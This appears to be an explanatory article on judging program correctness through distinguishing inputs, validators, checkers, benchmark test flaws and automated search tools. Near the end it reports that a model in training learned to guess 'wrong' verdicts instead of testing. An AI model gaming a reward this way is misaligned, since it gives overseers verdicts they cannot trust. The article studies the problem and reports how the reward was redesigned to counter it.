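Even very short programs can be hard to compare. Suppose one program takes four positive whole numbers and returns 1 if *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 0. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, in effect, that these programs are equivalent. In the 1980s Noam Elkies found a counterexample, and Roger Frye found the smallest one: 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. This input has only 23 digits, and anyone with a calculator that handles long numbers can check it. Finding it by random sampling would have been impractical. The programs differ only where the polynomial *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴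 − *d*⁴ is zero, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the probability of this is at most four in a million when each number is chosen at random from 1 to 1,000,000.

If the programs may run forever, checking inputs one at a time no longer works, because the search can get stuck on the first input. The usual remedy is to run both programs on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on. This eventually finds any input on which both programs return an output and the outputs differ.

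By running both programs, a judge cannot confirm that one returns an output and the other runs forever, because however long the judge waits, the second program might still stop a moment later. So the judge may have a distinguishing input without being able to verify it this way. A time limit solves this by replacing the undecidable question of whether a program runs forever on an input with one that is easy to answer, such as whether it takes more than two seconds.

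Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is also harder when they may run forever. A device that could tell whether any program halts would settle equivalence for programs that always halt, because one could use it to check whether a search for a difference ever stops. The device would not be enough for programs that may run forever.

### Separating a program from a limited set of alternatives

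If a judge can narrow a program's rivals down to a finite list, a finite set of tests can separate the program from every rival that isn't equivalent to it. The set needs only one distinguishing input for each of those rivals, so it is no larger than the list.

Far fewer test points are often enough. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, the expected number of test points needed to establish their equivalence is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. The bound only doubles when the set grows from a thousand programs to a million.

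Particular programs can need many more. Let *Z* again always return 0, and give it a thousand rivals, where rival number *i* returns 1 on input *i* and 0 on everything else. Only input *i* separates *Z* from rival *i*, so the test set must contain all thousand inputs. Zhu et al. call such inputs *critical points*, a term from work by Davis and Weyuker. If *Z* has a rival of this kind for every whole number, no finite test set is enough, although a finite set is enough for some infinite sets of rivals, such as polynomials of limited degree.

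In 1982, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied whether a computer can generate or recognise test sets that demonstrate a program's correctness, and related both problems to program equivalence. They distinguished two meanings of "demonstrate correctness", and Bergadano and Gunetti define the corresponding test sets in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996). A test set is *reliable* for a program if passing all the tests implies that the program is equivalent to a correct one. A test set is *adequate* for a program and a collection of alternatives if it distinguishes the program from every alternative that isn't equivalent to it.

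A reliable test set always exists and never needs more than one input. If the program is wrong, a single counterexample is enough, and if it is right, the empty set is enough. But choosing between them requires already knowing whether the program is right. Adequacy is more practical because it replaces the unknown correct program with a list of alternatives, often small variations on the program being tested. Budd and Angluin call this list the program's *neighbourhood*. If at least one program on the list is correct, an adequate test set exposes any error in the program being tested.

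Generating adequate tests is still as hard as deciding equivalence within the neighbourhood. Budd and colleagues give the argument in one direction. If a method always produced an adequate test set, we could run the program and any neighbour on it, and the two would be equivalent if and only if they agreed on every test. Recognising an adequate set is no easier, because when a program has only one neighbour, the empty set is adequate exactly when the two are equivalent.

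Conversely, Bergadano and Gunetti prove that if equivalence is decidable for a finite set of alternatives, a simple loop produces an adequate test set. The loop picks an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far. If some input distinguishes the two, the loop adds that input to the tests. Otherwise, it discards the alternative as equivalent. It stops when no remaining alternative passes every test.

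If D is the program and A, B and C are the alternatives, the loop might start with C and add the test [1, 2], on which C returns 2 and D returns 3. A and B both pass this test. The loop might then add [3, 3, −1] to eliminate B and [−3, −1] to eliminate A, leaving no alternatives. Starting with [2, −5, 3, 4] instead would have eliminated B and C together and saved one test. For programs whose equivalence is undecidable, Bergadano and Gunetti replace the equivalence check with a time-limited search, so their system may discard an alternative that differs from the program.

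Mutation testing usually generates only the closest neighbours, those with one small change, in the hope that tests which eliminate them will also eliminate more distant ones. Budd and colleagues prove that this hope is justified for certain *decision tables*, which list rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions". A rule may require a condition to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. Each mutant changes one "ignore" to "true" or "false". A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has over a million possible inputs but at most 400 such mutants, so 400 tests are enough to eliminate every mutant that isn't equivalent. If every rule has a different set of actions and the tests use every rule at least once, the same tests also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions.

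The result fails without the requirement that every rule has its own actions. Budd and colleagues compare two tables with four conditions. One takes an action when conditions 1 and 3 are both true or both false, and the other takes it when conditions 2 and 4 are both true or both false. Eight tests eliminate every mutant of the first table, and the second table passes all eight. Yet the tables disagree on the other eight possible inputs, so an input chosen at random would have an even chance of distinguishing them.

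## Which inputs count as valid evidence?

Program D, the corrected version of program A, needs a first element to start from, so it crashes on the empty list, while A returns 0. The empty list is not an allowed input, and anyone who counted it as a test would choose A, which fails on every list of negative numbers, over D, which is correct on every allowed list.

But the empty list is outside the task, so it is in neither correct set. We could add a line to D that returns 0 on an empty list, and a line to A that makes it crash there. The difference would then point the other way, but neither correct set would have changed. So the difference can't be evidence about which correct set is larger. (If people are going to submit empty lists, they will care what happens. But then the specification is wrong, and someone should correct it before comparing the programs.)

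An allowed input can also be misleading. The judge may reject correct answers, the result may depend on the machine running the code, or the test may check for something that isn't in the task description.

### Forbidden inputs

In a contest hack, one contestant tries to make another's program fail, and so has an incentive to submit an input that breaks the problem's rules. Codeforces therefore runs the problem's validator on the input before counting it against the program. Codeforces lists numbers above their upper limit, graphs that lack a required connection and graphs that should be trees but aren't among the usual violations. It also wants validators to be as strict as possible about spaces, line ends and leading zeros, since a stray space might make a correct program fail.

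A good validator is short. MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, recommends giving the limits in the command that reads the data, so that a single line can read *n* numbers and reject any outside −100 to 100. But many constraints are harder to express than a range. A validator that is too loose accepts forbidden inputs, on which correct programs may fail, and one that is too strict rejects allowed inputs that would have exposed a bug. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a system that writes contest problems with language models and uses a validator mainly to keep correct programs from failing on forbidden inputs.

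Forbidden inputs are common when nobody screens them. CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems for training language models, contains many tests that its makers produced by altering existing ones. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 67.1% of these 1.18 million generated tests passed validators.

Wang and colleagues also tried the tests on 1.72 million contest programs already labelled correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, so anyone who tried them only on faulty programs would have thought them excellent. Wang and colleagues found that the main causes were forbidden inputs and missing checkers for problems with several acceptable outputs.

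### Can a language model write the validator?

Wang and colleagues built a replacement in which one language model writes a program that generates inputs and another writes a validator. When the validator rejects an input, its error message goes back to the first model, which revises the generator.

The validator can also be wrong. If a coding mistake makes it reject allowed inputs, the sample inputs in the problem statement will often reveal this, because a correct validator must accept them. But if the model left out a constraint, the samples won't reveal the omission, because they satisfy every constraint and pass either way. Wang and colleagues had no automatic check for such omissions.

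He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, instruct the model to check everything the problem statement "guarantees", unless the check would be too slow or complicated. One problem guarantees that a set of sticks cannot form a polygon, which the validator can confirm by checking that the longest stick is at least as long as the others combined. In another, the input is a list of sums computed from a hidden ordering of the numbers 1 to *n*. Checking that such an ordering exists would mean solving the problem, so the validator checks only the size of the list and relies on the generator to compute the sums from a real ordering.

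A second filter catches some invalid inputs that the validator misses. He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions on the inputs, look for two that agree on more than 90% of them, and keep the inputs on which those two agree. Correct solutions may disagree on a forbidden input, because each can rely on the broken constraint in a different way. However, the filter can also discard good evidence. If one of the two solutions has a rare bug, the filter removes exactly the inputs that expose it. For 6.62% of the 32,500 problems, all of the trusted solutions were wrong.

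### CodeHacker

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for hacks against contest programs. The system first has a language model attack the validator, before anyone relies on it. A hack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The model supplies only the input and the trusted solution computes the answer, so the model cannot invent one.

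The model first writes a validator from the problem statement. It then looks for a forbidden input that the validator accepts and an unusual but allowed input that it rejects. For the largest-sum task, it might try an empty list, which is forbidden, and a list with a single element, which is allowed. If the validator gets either kind of input wrong, the model uses the failed case to rewrite it. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds in a row find no flaw.

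Shi and colleagues give an example of each kind of flaw from the CodeContests+ validators. In a problem about memory blocks of size 2ᵇ, *b* could be any whole number from 0 to 29, but the validator rejected 0. No test could include a block of size 1, so a program that mishandled such blocks would have passed. In a problem about a social network of up to 2,000 people, the statement allowed at most 100,000 friendships, but the validator allowed one for every possible pair, or 1,999,000. A correct program that was fast enough for 100,000 friendships could run out of time on an input nearly twenty times as large.

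The model also tests the checker in the same way, by trying to make it accept a wrong output and reject a right one. If the model mislabels a wrong output as right, that error could corrupt the repaired checker. Shi and colleagues therefore use only very small inputs, make the model derive the right output step by step, and have a second model review the result.

One of the faulty checkers was for a problem that asks for a phone number in groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The checker deleted all spaces before examining the output, so for the number 12345 it would have accepted "12 3-45", although the problem allows only digits and hyphens.

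These attacks can still miss an overlooked constraint, because the models that write and attack the validator work from the same problem statement and may misread it in the same way. Some checks are also too hard to write. For example, a statement may guarantee that a graph has a path through every point exactly once, but deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete. Shi and colleagues had human experts write or repair the tools in these cases, which they say make up less than 5% of the total.

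The improvements were tested by adding them one at a time on 1,000 problems that need a custom checker. The "correct" and "incorrect" labels come from the original contest verdicts.

| Tests and tools | Incorrect programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| with the repaired validator | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| and the repaired checker | 84.04% | 96.62% |
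| and the new hacks | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The repaired validator made the tests slightly worse at rejecting incorrect programs. Shi and colleagues explain that some of these programs had previously failed only on forbidden inputs. The original figure of 82.18% included those correct verdicts, even though failing on a forbidden input is not evidence that a program is incorrect.

Most of the improvement came from the hacks. The hacks also lowered the share of correct programs accepted, from 96.62% to 96.38%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to real bugs that the contests' own tests had missed. This is plausible because experts inspected 600 randomly chosen hacks and found every one valid. If 1 in 200 hacks were invalid, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no invalid ones in a sample of 600. But the hacks can't explain why 3.38% of the correct programs were already failing before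 they were added. Those failures may be due to bugs that the older tests had already found or to remaining errors in the tools.

On a wider sample of 2,000 problems, CodeHacker's validators accepted 99.66% of the CodeContests+ tests and 97.32% of those from He and colleagues. We would expect this order, since only He and colleagues let a validator skip constraints. But both percentages depend on CodeHacker's validators being correct.

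The system's success at hacking depends heavily on the model. Its targets were programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the official tests. It hacked 64.83% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini's rate fell to 46.60% when the model could not revise failed attempts, partly because many first attempts violated the problem's constraints.

### Undefined behaviour in C and C++

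When the candidates are C compilers, the input is a program, and it is much harder to tell whether that program is allowed. The C standard gives no meaning to a program that reads outside an array, uses a variable before setting it, or adds two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Programmers call this *undefined behaviour*, and a compiler may do anything with such a program.

Two correct compilers can produce different outputs from the same program and input. Suppose a program tests whether *x* + 1 > *x*, where *x* is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. With one compiler, the sum wraps around to a large negative number, so the test is false. Another compiler replaces the test with "true", which is correct whenever *x* + 1 doesn't overflow.

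The standard also leaves some behaviour *unspecified*, which means the compiler may choose any of several options that the standard provides. One example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. A program that depends on this order is a legitimate input with several acceptable outputs.

Undefined behaviour counts differently when the candidates are ordinary C programs, because an input that triggers it can still be valid. If the largest-sum task allows elements up to a billion, the list [1000000000, 1000000000, 1000000000] is a valid input. A candidate that stores the sum in a signed 32-bit integer will overflow on it, which is a bug in the candidate. Its output may be right with one compiler and wrong with another, so the judge should record which compiler and settings produced the failure.

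*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which tests compilers by generating random C programs that avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour. For instance, the programs divide numbers by calling a small function that first checks whether the division is safe and returns the first number if it isn't. Csmith also tracks where pointers can point and which variables each expression changes. Every generated program ends by printing a checksum of its variables, so if a program prints different checksums when compiled with two compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs this way.

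Shortening a valid input can make it invalid. For example, the list [−3, −1] favours D over A. A program that removes elements for as long as A and D still behave differently would first reach a list with one negative number, such as [−3], which is still a deciding input. It would then remove that element too, because A and D also behave differently on the empty list. But the empty list is not a valid input, so that difference can't show which solution is better.

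The same thing happens with C programs. Deleting "= 5" from "int x = 5" leaves a variable without a value, and the program may then print different numbers under two compilers for a reason unrelated to the original bug. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (2012), Regehr, Chen and colleagues address this problem by checking each shortened program for undefined behaviour, as well as checking that the compilers still disagree.

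Undefined behaviour is also why a tool that checks compilers shouldn't require optimised code to be equivalent to the original. Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues presented in 2021, checks optimisations in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. It checks for refinement in the compilers' sense, which means the optimised code may do only what the original was allowed to do.

Replacing *x* + 1 > *x* with "true" passes this check. When the addition overflows, the old code may give any result, and "true" is one of them. The reverse replacement fails, because the old code could only give "true" and the new code might give "false". A test for equality would reject both replacements, including the correct one. Lopes and colleagues found 47 new bugs by running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests. (It follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss some.)

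### Several acceptable outputs

Many tasks have more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is true of about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, and He and colleagues needed a special output check for 25.4% of theirs. A typical problem is to put a set of jobs in order when some must come before others. If there are ten jobs and none depends on another, all 3,628,800 possible orders are right. A checker can test a proposed order without listing them all, by confirming that each job comes after the ones it depends on.

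Without such a checker, two candidates that print different correct orders appear to disagree, and whichever happens to match the reference solution wins. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which also generates tests with a language model, has the model decide for each problem whether comparing text is enough. It instructs the model to use a checker when several outputs are valid, when decimal outputs have a permitted error, or when the format can vary, for example in the order of the lines.

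Decimal numbers need a checker because computers round them. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two correct programs can therefore print different results just by adding in a different order. Contest problems normally state a tolerance, and the ready-made checkers that Wang and colleagues supply allow an error of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

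The judge should apply the tolerance to each candidate separately. If the true answer is 0 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, then 0.0000009 and −0.0000009 are both acceptable, even though they differ by more than the tolerance. If the reference solution returned the first number, a checker that compared outputs with it would reject the second. The reference solution therefore has to be much more accurate than the candidates need to be.

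### Results that vary between runs

Some programs make random choices, so one run doesn't show how they usually behave. If a program fails on a certain input in 10% of runs, the chance that ten runs all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and it takes 29 runs to bring this below 5%. The specification also has to state how often the program must be right. One failure is enough to reject a program that must always be right, but if it only has to be right 99% of the time, the judge must estimate how often it fails.

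Time limits raise a similar problem, even for programs that make no random choices. With a two-second limit, a program that takes 1.9 seconds on one machine may fail on another, or on the same machine when it is busy. Shi and colleagues reproduced the Windows compilers and settings that Codeforces uses so their time and memory verdicts would match the site's. Deng and colleagues, whose judge also checks that each input is legal, ran every program in their test set several times to make sure its verdict didn't change.

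A difference in speed is much better evidence when it is large. He et al. describe a program that sums the distances from every point of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. The program is fast on random trees because the paths are short. But if 100,000 points form a single chain, it takes about five billion steps, while a good program needs about 100,000. No plausible difference between machines would change which program is faster.

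### Tests that are stricter than the task

Even when the input is allowed and the result is reliable, a test can be unfair because it requires something that the task description leaves out. For example, if a test for the largest-sum task called a function named "best_segment", and the task had never mentioned that name, a program that computes every sum correctly could fail because its function has a different name.

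This has happened on a large scale in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A language model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its fix. The tests come from the project developers' own fix, so they can depend on choices that the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to fix problems with the tests in an earlier version. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised people to stop using it. An audit covered 27.6% of the set, 138 tasks that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

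OpenAI divided the flaws into two main groups. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had other defects.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set. Flaws are probably less common among the 362 unaudited tasks, because the auditors chose tasks that were difficult for models, and an unfair test makes a task more difficult.

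The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, which makes unfair tests even more misleading. A model that has memorised the developers' repair may use the function name the test requires, while one that solves the problem independently probably won't. If only the first model's solution passes, the test favours it for memorising the repair, even if both solutions work.

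OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. Its tasks require a model to add a feature that passes new tests without breaking what already works. On the 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then looked for flawed tasks with an automated procedure that used the models' attempts, records of how those attempts failed, and information about each task.

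Such audits become more important as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that 73 of the 731 tasks were unfair and every model failed them. At a pass rate of 23.3%, they would account for 13% of the failures. At 80.3%, they would account for about half, so a failed test would be poor evidence that the solution was wrong.

### When the specification is unclear

Sometimes the description doesn't determine which output is correct. Suppose the largest-sum task had left out the words "of one or more elements". Then [−3, −1] favours A if the segment may be empty and D if it may not. A validator or checker can't resolve this, because whoever writes it has to choose one of the two readings first.

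The person who set the task has to decide whether the answer for [−3, −1] should be 0 or −1, and the input makes that question easy to ask. It is best not to reveal which candidate gave which answer, so that a preference for one of them doesn't influence the decision. Until there is an answer, the input shows that the specification is ambiguous, but it is no reason to prefer either program.

The rest of the description often helps. If it mentions "a list of integers" without excluding the empty list, but also requires a segment of at least one element, the empty list has no right answer and was presumably never meant to be an input. In other cases, the specification needs repair. Work on Alive2 led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual. Wang and colleagues removed contest problems with unclear requirements or missing limits on the input.

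Before relying on a deciding input, a judge should therefore check the following:

1. The specification allows the input. This includes any guarantees that the validator skips, and if someone has shortened the input, the judge has to check the shortened version again.
2. The right answer comes from somewhere other than the candidates, such as a calculation by hand or a reference solution that the judge has reason to trust.
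3. The losing output breaks a requirement that is actually in the task description. Differing from the reference solution's output is not enough.
4. The winning output meets every requirement. Otherwise both candidates may be wrong.
5. The result stays the same when the judge repeats the run with the compiler, machine and time limit that the task prescribes. If a candidate makes random choices, the judge needs enough runs to tell whether it meets the required success rate.

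## How are distinguishing inputs found in practice?

Every search for a distinguishing input ends with running both candidates on an input and comparing the outputs. Search methods differ in how they choose the inputs to try. Some need only the input format, while others use the programs' code or the results of earlier runs.

### Random generation

A random generator is a short program that prints a new allowed input each time it runs. The tester runs both candidates on one input after another until their outputs differ. This takes little effort, requires no access to the code, and quickly exposes bugs that affect many inputs.

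For rarer bugs, success depends on the generator. Programs A and D differ only on lists that contain only negative numbers. If a generator picks each element at random from −10 to 10, a one-element list distinguishes them 48% of the time, a five-element list 2.4% of the time, and a twenty-element list about once in 2.8 million tries. Programs B and D always agree on lists of one or two elements, so distinguishing them takes a longer list. A tester who doesn't know the bug should therefore mix short and long lists and add whatever special kinds they can think of, such as lists with only negative numbers.

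Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters. For each contest problem, a language model wrote 64 programs and eight random input generators, each of which produced eight inputs. For each input, they ran all 64 programs and gave one vote to every program in the largest group with the same output. They then chose the program with the most votes. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than the 64 random ones. The vote never used the official answers, so the official inputs must have been better at separating the programs.

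### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A *fuzzer* is a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer saves it and tries small changes to it. Suppose a program checks whether a list has more than 100 elements and, if so, whether the first element is 7. Random lists rarely pass both checks, but the fuzzer can save a long list that passes the first check and then change its first element.

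He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use a fuzzer to choose among programs written by a language model. Their system, DiffCodeGen, has five steps:

1. The language model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. DiffCodeGen picks one of them, usually at random, and fuzzes it for a minute.
3. It runs all 18 programs on the inputs that the fuzzer saved.
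4. For each pair of programs, it calculates the share of inputs on which they behave differently.
5. It uses these shares to sort the programs into two groups, and returns the most central program in the larger group.

When GPT-4o mini wrote the solutions, DiffCodeGen raised the share of contest problems solved from 40.9% to 54.4% and took 22 minutes. A version of S*, a method in which a language model writes the inputs, reached 47.7% and took 9.9 hours. Across all the models and settings, DiffCodeGen's gains ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points.

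The fuzzer searches for new code, which isn't the same as searching for disagreement. The list [−3, 1, 1] already takes program A through every branch. Program A's bug is a wrong starting value, so a list of only negative numbers reaches nothing new, and coverage gives the fuzzer no reason to look for one. (It may still try one by chance.)

Fuzzing only one candidate can also miss a special case that another candidate handles, because the fuzzed program has no branch for the fuzzer to find. Candidates often differ in this way, so the choice of which one to fuzz can matter, although He, Wang and colleagues expect it to make little difference because all the candidates are meant to do the same task.

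Fuzzers also work better on numbers, strings and simple lists than on complex inputs, such as objects whose parts must be consistent with each other. If the candidates are functions rather than complete programs, a language model first has to write code that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into arguments. This code worked for 94.5% of tasks on average. For the rest, DiffCodeGen returned the program it had picked for fuzzing without comparing it with the others.

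The last step fails if most candidates share a mistake, because the larger group is then wrong. He, Wang and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, score each program using the recorded inputs and outputs. The success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.9% for programs written by the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, but barely changed for those written by GPT-4.1 mini itself and by GPT-5 nano.

### Symbolic execution

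*Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which conditions lead to each output. A tool called a solver then looks for values that meet those conditions.

Take programs A and D and a list with one element, *x*. D returns *x*. A returns *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The solver therefore has to answer two questions:

- Is there an *x* with *x* > 0 and *x* ≠ *x*? No, so the programs agree on every positive number.
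- Is there an *x* with *x* ≤ 0 and 0 ≠ *x*? Yes, for example −1.

So [−1] distinguishes A from D, and the solver found it without guessing. The "no" answer is useful too, because it proves that the programs agree on infinitely many inputs, which running them on examples can't do.

The main difficulty is the number of paths through a program. If each element of a list can send the program one of two ways, the program has over a million paths for a list of 20 elements. Some arithmetic, such as the equation in Euler's conjecture, can also be too hard for solvers.

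*Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models* (Fan, 2024) uses both fuzzing and symbolic execution to look for distinguishing inputs. A fuzzer can get through long runs that have too many paths for a solver, while a solver can satisfy a narrow condition such as *x* = 731 that a fuzzer might never hit. Both tend to fail when the inputs must meet complicated constraints. If the input has to be a connected graph, for example, a fuzzer's small changes will often disconnect it, and a solver needs the whole requirement written as a formula.

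### A language model that learns from failed attempts

A language model can read two programs and guess an input on which their outputs differ. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) starts with two programs and an example input on which they return the same output. When a guess fails, it gives the model the results to use in its next guess.

1. Mokav runs both programs on the example and records their variables. It looks for a value that a variable takes in one program but never in the other.
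2. It gives the model both programs, a description of each that the model wrote earlier, the example with its output, and any such value.
3. The model proposes ten inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them.
4. If the outputs differ on any of these, the search ends. Otherwise, Mokav reports what happened on the first of the ten and asks for more, for up to ten rounds in total.

In one case, the programs take four stick lengths, sort them, and check whether the first three or the last three can form a triangle or only a flat "segment". Both print "TRIANGLE" on the example, 4 2 1 3. The model proposed 5 2 1 3, which sorts to 1, 2, 3, 5. Since 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5, no triangle is possible, and the right output is "SEGMENT". One program prints this, but the other misspells it as "SIGMENT".

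Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from Codeforces. Each pair was a contestant's last wrong answer to a problem and the same person's first accepted answer. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found a distinguishing input for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% by the tenth. With GPT-4o, it reached 85.5%. A simpler prompt, which gave GPT-3.5 only one of the two programs and no example, succeeded on 37.3% of pairs with 100 inputs per pair.

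The details of earlier runs mattered less than the example. Without the outputs and variable values, Mokav still succeeded on 79.4% of pairs. When the example was removed too, it succeeded on only 26.3%, mainly because the model then lacked information about the input format. The problem statement would normally describe that format, but Mokav's prompt doesn't include it.

Mokav did worse on long programs. Its success rate was 96% for the shortest tenth of the pairs and 72% for the longest tenth. For 178 pairs, no version of Mokav found a distinguishing input, and most of these pairs required exact arithmetic. In one, both programs divide *n* by *k* and drop the fraction, but one uses floating-point division and the other uses whole-number division. They agree on small numbers, but when *n* is 9,007,199,254,740,993 and *k* is 1, the floating-point result is too small by 1, because the usual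 64-bit floating-point format can't represent this value of *n* exactly. The programs agree on some other large numbers, so a model that tries a large number can still miss the difference.

### Shrinking an input

Inputs found by a search are often much larger than necessary, which makes them hard to check by hand. The usual way to shrink them is *delta debugging*, in which a tool removes a large piece of the input and runs both programs again. If they still behave differently, it keeps the shorter input; otherwise, it puts the piece back and tries another. When it can't remove any more large pieces, it tries smaller ones, down to single elements. It can then try replacing the remaining numbers with smaller ones.

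Shortening an input can change which program it favours, even if every shortened input is allowed. On [2, −5, 3, 4], program A returns the right answer, 7, and B returns 4. Removing either half makes the programs agree, but removing just the 2 leaves [−5, 3, 4], on which they still return 7 and 4. If the tool then removes 3 and 4 together, [−5] remains. The tool keeps this list because the outputs still differ, with A returning 0 and B returning −5. But the right answer is now −5, so the shortened input favours B.

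To prevent this, the tool has to check after each removal that the same program is still right and the other still wrong, which requires a checker or a reference solution. With this check, the tool would stop removing elements at [−5, 3, 4] and could then reduce the numbers to get [−1, 1, 1]. For that input, the right answer is 2, A returns 2, and B returns 1.

Some inputs have to be large. If a program is correct but slow, a small input won't push it past the time limit.

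### Training a model to separate two programs

Ma and colleagues built the Agentic Verifier, a language model trained specifically to find distinguishing inputs. It receives a problem and two programs, and it can run tests in Python or C++ over several turns. It then submits a generator that prints one input.

Ma and colleagues had a larger model look for inputs that distinguish two programs, and trained a smaller model to imitate about 60,000 successful attempts. They then improved the smaller model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task repeatedly and training favours the attempts with higher rewards. The reward was −1 for an invalid input or no input, 0 if both programs returned the same output, and 1 if their outputs differed. Training focused on difficult pairs of programs, including pairs with very few distinguishing inputs.

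This reward doesn't depend on which program is right. The model would earn 1 for separating B from C with [3, 3, −1], even though both are wrong on that list. Training therefore doesn't need the right answer for every new input, but it doesn't specifically teach the model to find deciding inputs. To choose a program, Ma and colleagues used the same vote as in their experiment with random inputs.

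The table shows the percentage of problems solved after choosing among 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba. Both search methods used 512 inputs per problem.

| Problem set | No search (random choice) | Random inputs | Agentic Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
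| CodeForces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

The trained model did better on every set, though only slightly on OJBench. With programs by the larger Qwen3-235B, its advantage on the hardest OJBench problems was much greater, at 44.0% against 24.7%. Although the comparison used equal numbers of inputs, the Agentic Verifier needs much more compute because each input requires a separate conversation, while a random generator can print hundreds of inputs with almost none.

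Training also mattered more than size. In a smaller test with 64 inputs per problem, searching with the untrained Qwen3-235B led to the right choice on 79.5% of LiveCodeBench problems. The trained model, about one-eighth as large, reached 82.4%.

One of the inputs it found separates two programs that had both passed all of a benchmark's tests. The problem is to find the highest total score in a game where a player repeatedly removes two adjacent numbers from a list and scores the difference between them, until at most one number is left. On [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one program returned 159 and the other 167.

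A judge can settle this by hand. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. The numbers on each side of the one left over must disappear in pairs, so the one left over must be 98, 2, 25 or 96. In each case, the score can't exceed the sum of the three largest of the other six numbers minus the sum of the three smallest. These limits are 157, 99, 122 and 159, so 167 is impossible and 159 is the right answer. The second program ignored the rule that the two numbers must be adjacent when the player removes them.

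### Searching for a bug in one program

Arbiter, the model that Deng and colleagues trained, receives only one program. It can write and run its own tests but has no access to the official tests, a reference solution, a validator or a checker. At the end, it classifies the program as correct or incorrect. If it classifies the program as incorrect, it also explains the bug and submits a generator for an input that should expose it.

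A successful input is a counterexample, and it becomes a deciding input if a rival program gets it right. A judge can try it on any number of rivals, but it can't decide between two programs that make the same mistake, as B and C do on [2, −5, 3, 4].

The reward for rejecting a faulty program has five parts:

| What Arbiter gets right | Reward |
|---|---|
| It says the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| Its generator runs | 0.05 |
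| The input is allowed | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| It names the type of failure | 0.05 |

Deng and colleagues gave such a small reward for the verdict because, in an earlier trial, the model had learned to guess "wrong" instead of testing. The share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to over 70% in that trial. A correct "accepted" verdict still receives the full 1.00 without any evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct on every input. Guessing "accepted" would rarely be rewarded in training, though, since only 15% of the programs were correct.

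Deng and colleagues tested Arbiter on more than 2,100 faulty programs from the USA Computing Olympiad and from UOJ-Bench, a benchmark based on another contest site. The table shows the percentage of faulty programs for which each model found a working counterexample. The hard UOJ-Bench programs had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input on which they failed.

| Model | Could run code | UOJ-Bench, hard | USACO, hard | All programs |
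|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | no | 10.85 | 21.65 | 16.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | yes | 31.47 | 45.88 | 40.61 |
| Arbiter (trained from Qwen3.6-35B) | yes | 50.66 | 79.38 | 62.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 67.06 | 87.61 | 75.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 77.01 | 91.97 | 81.51 |
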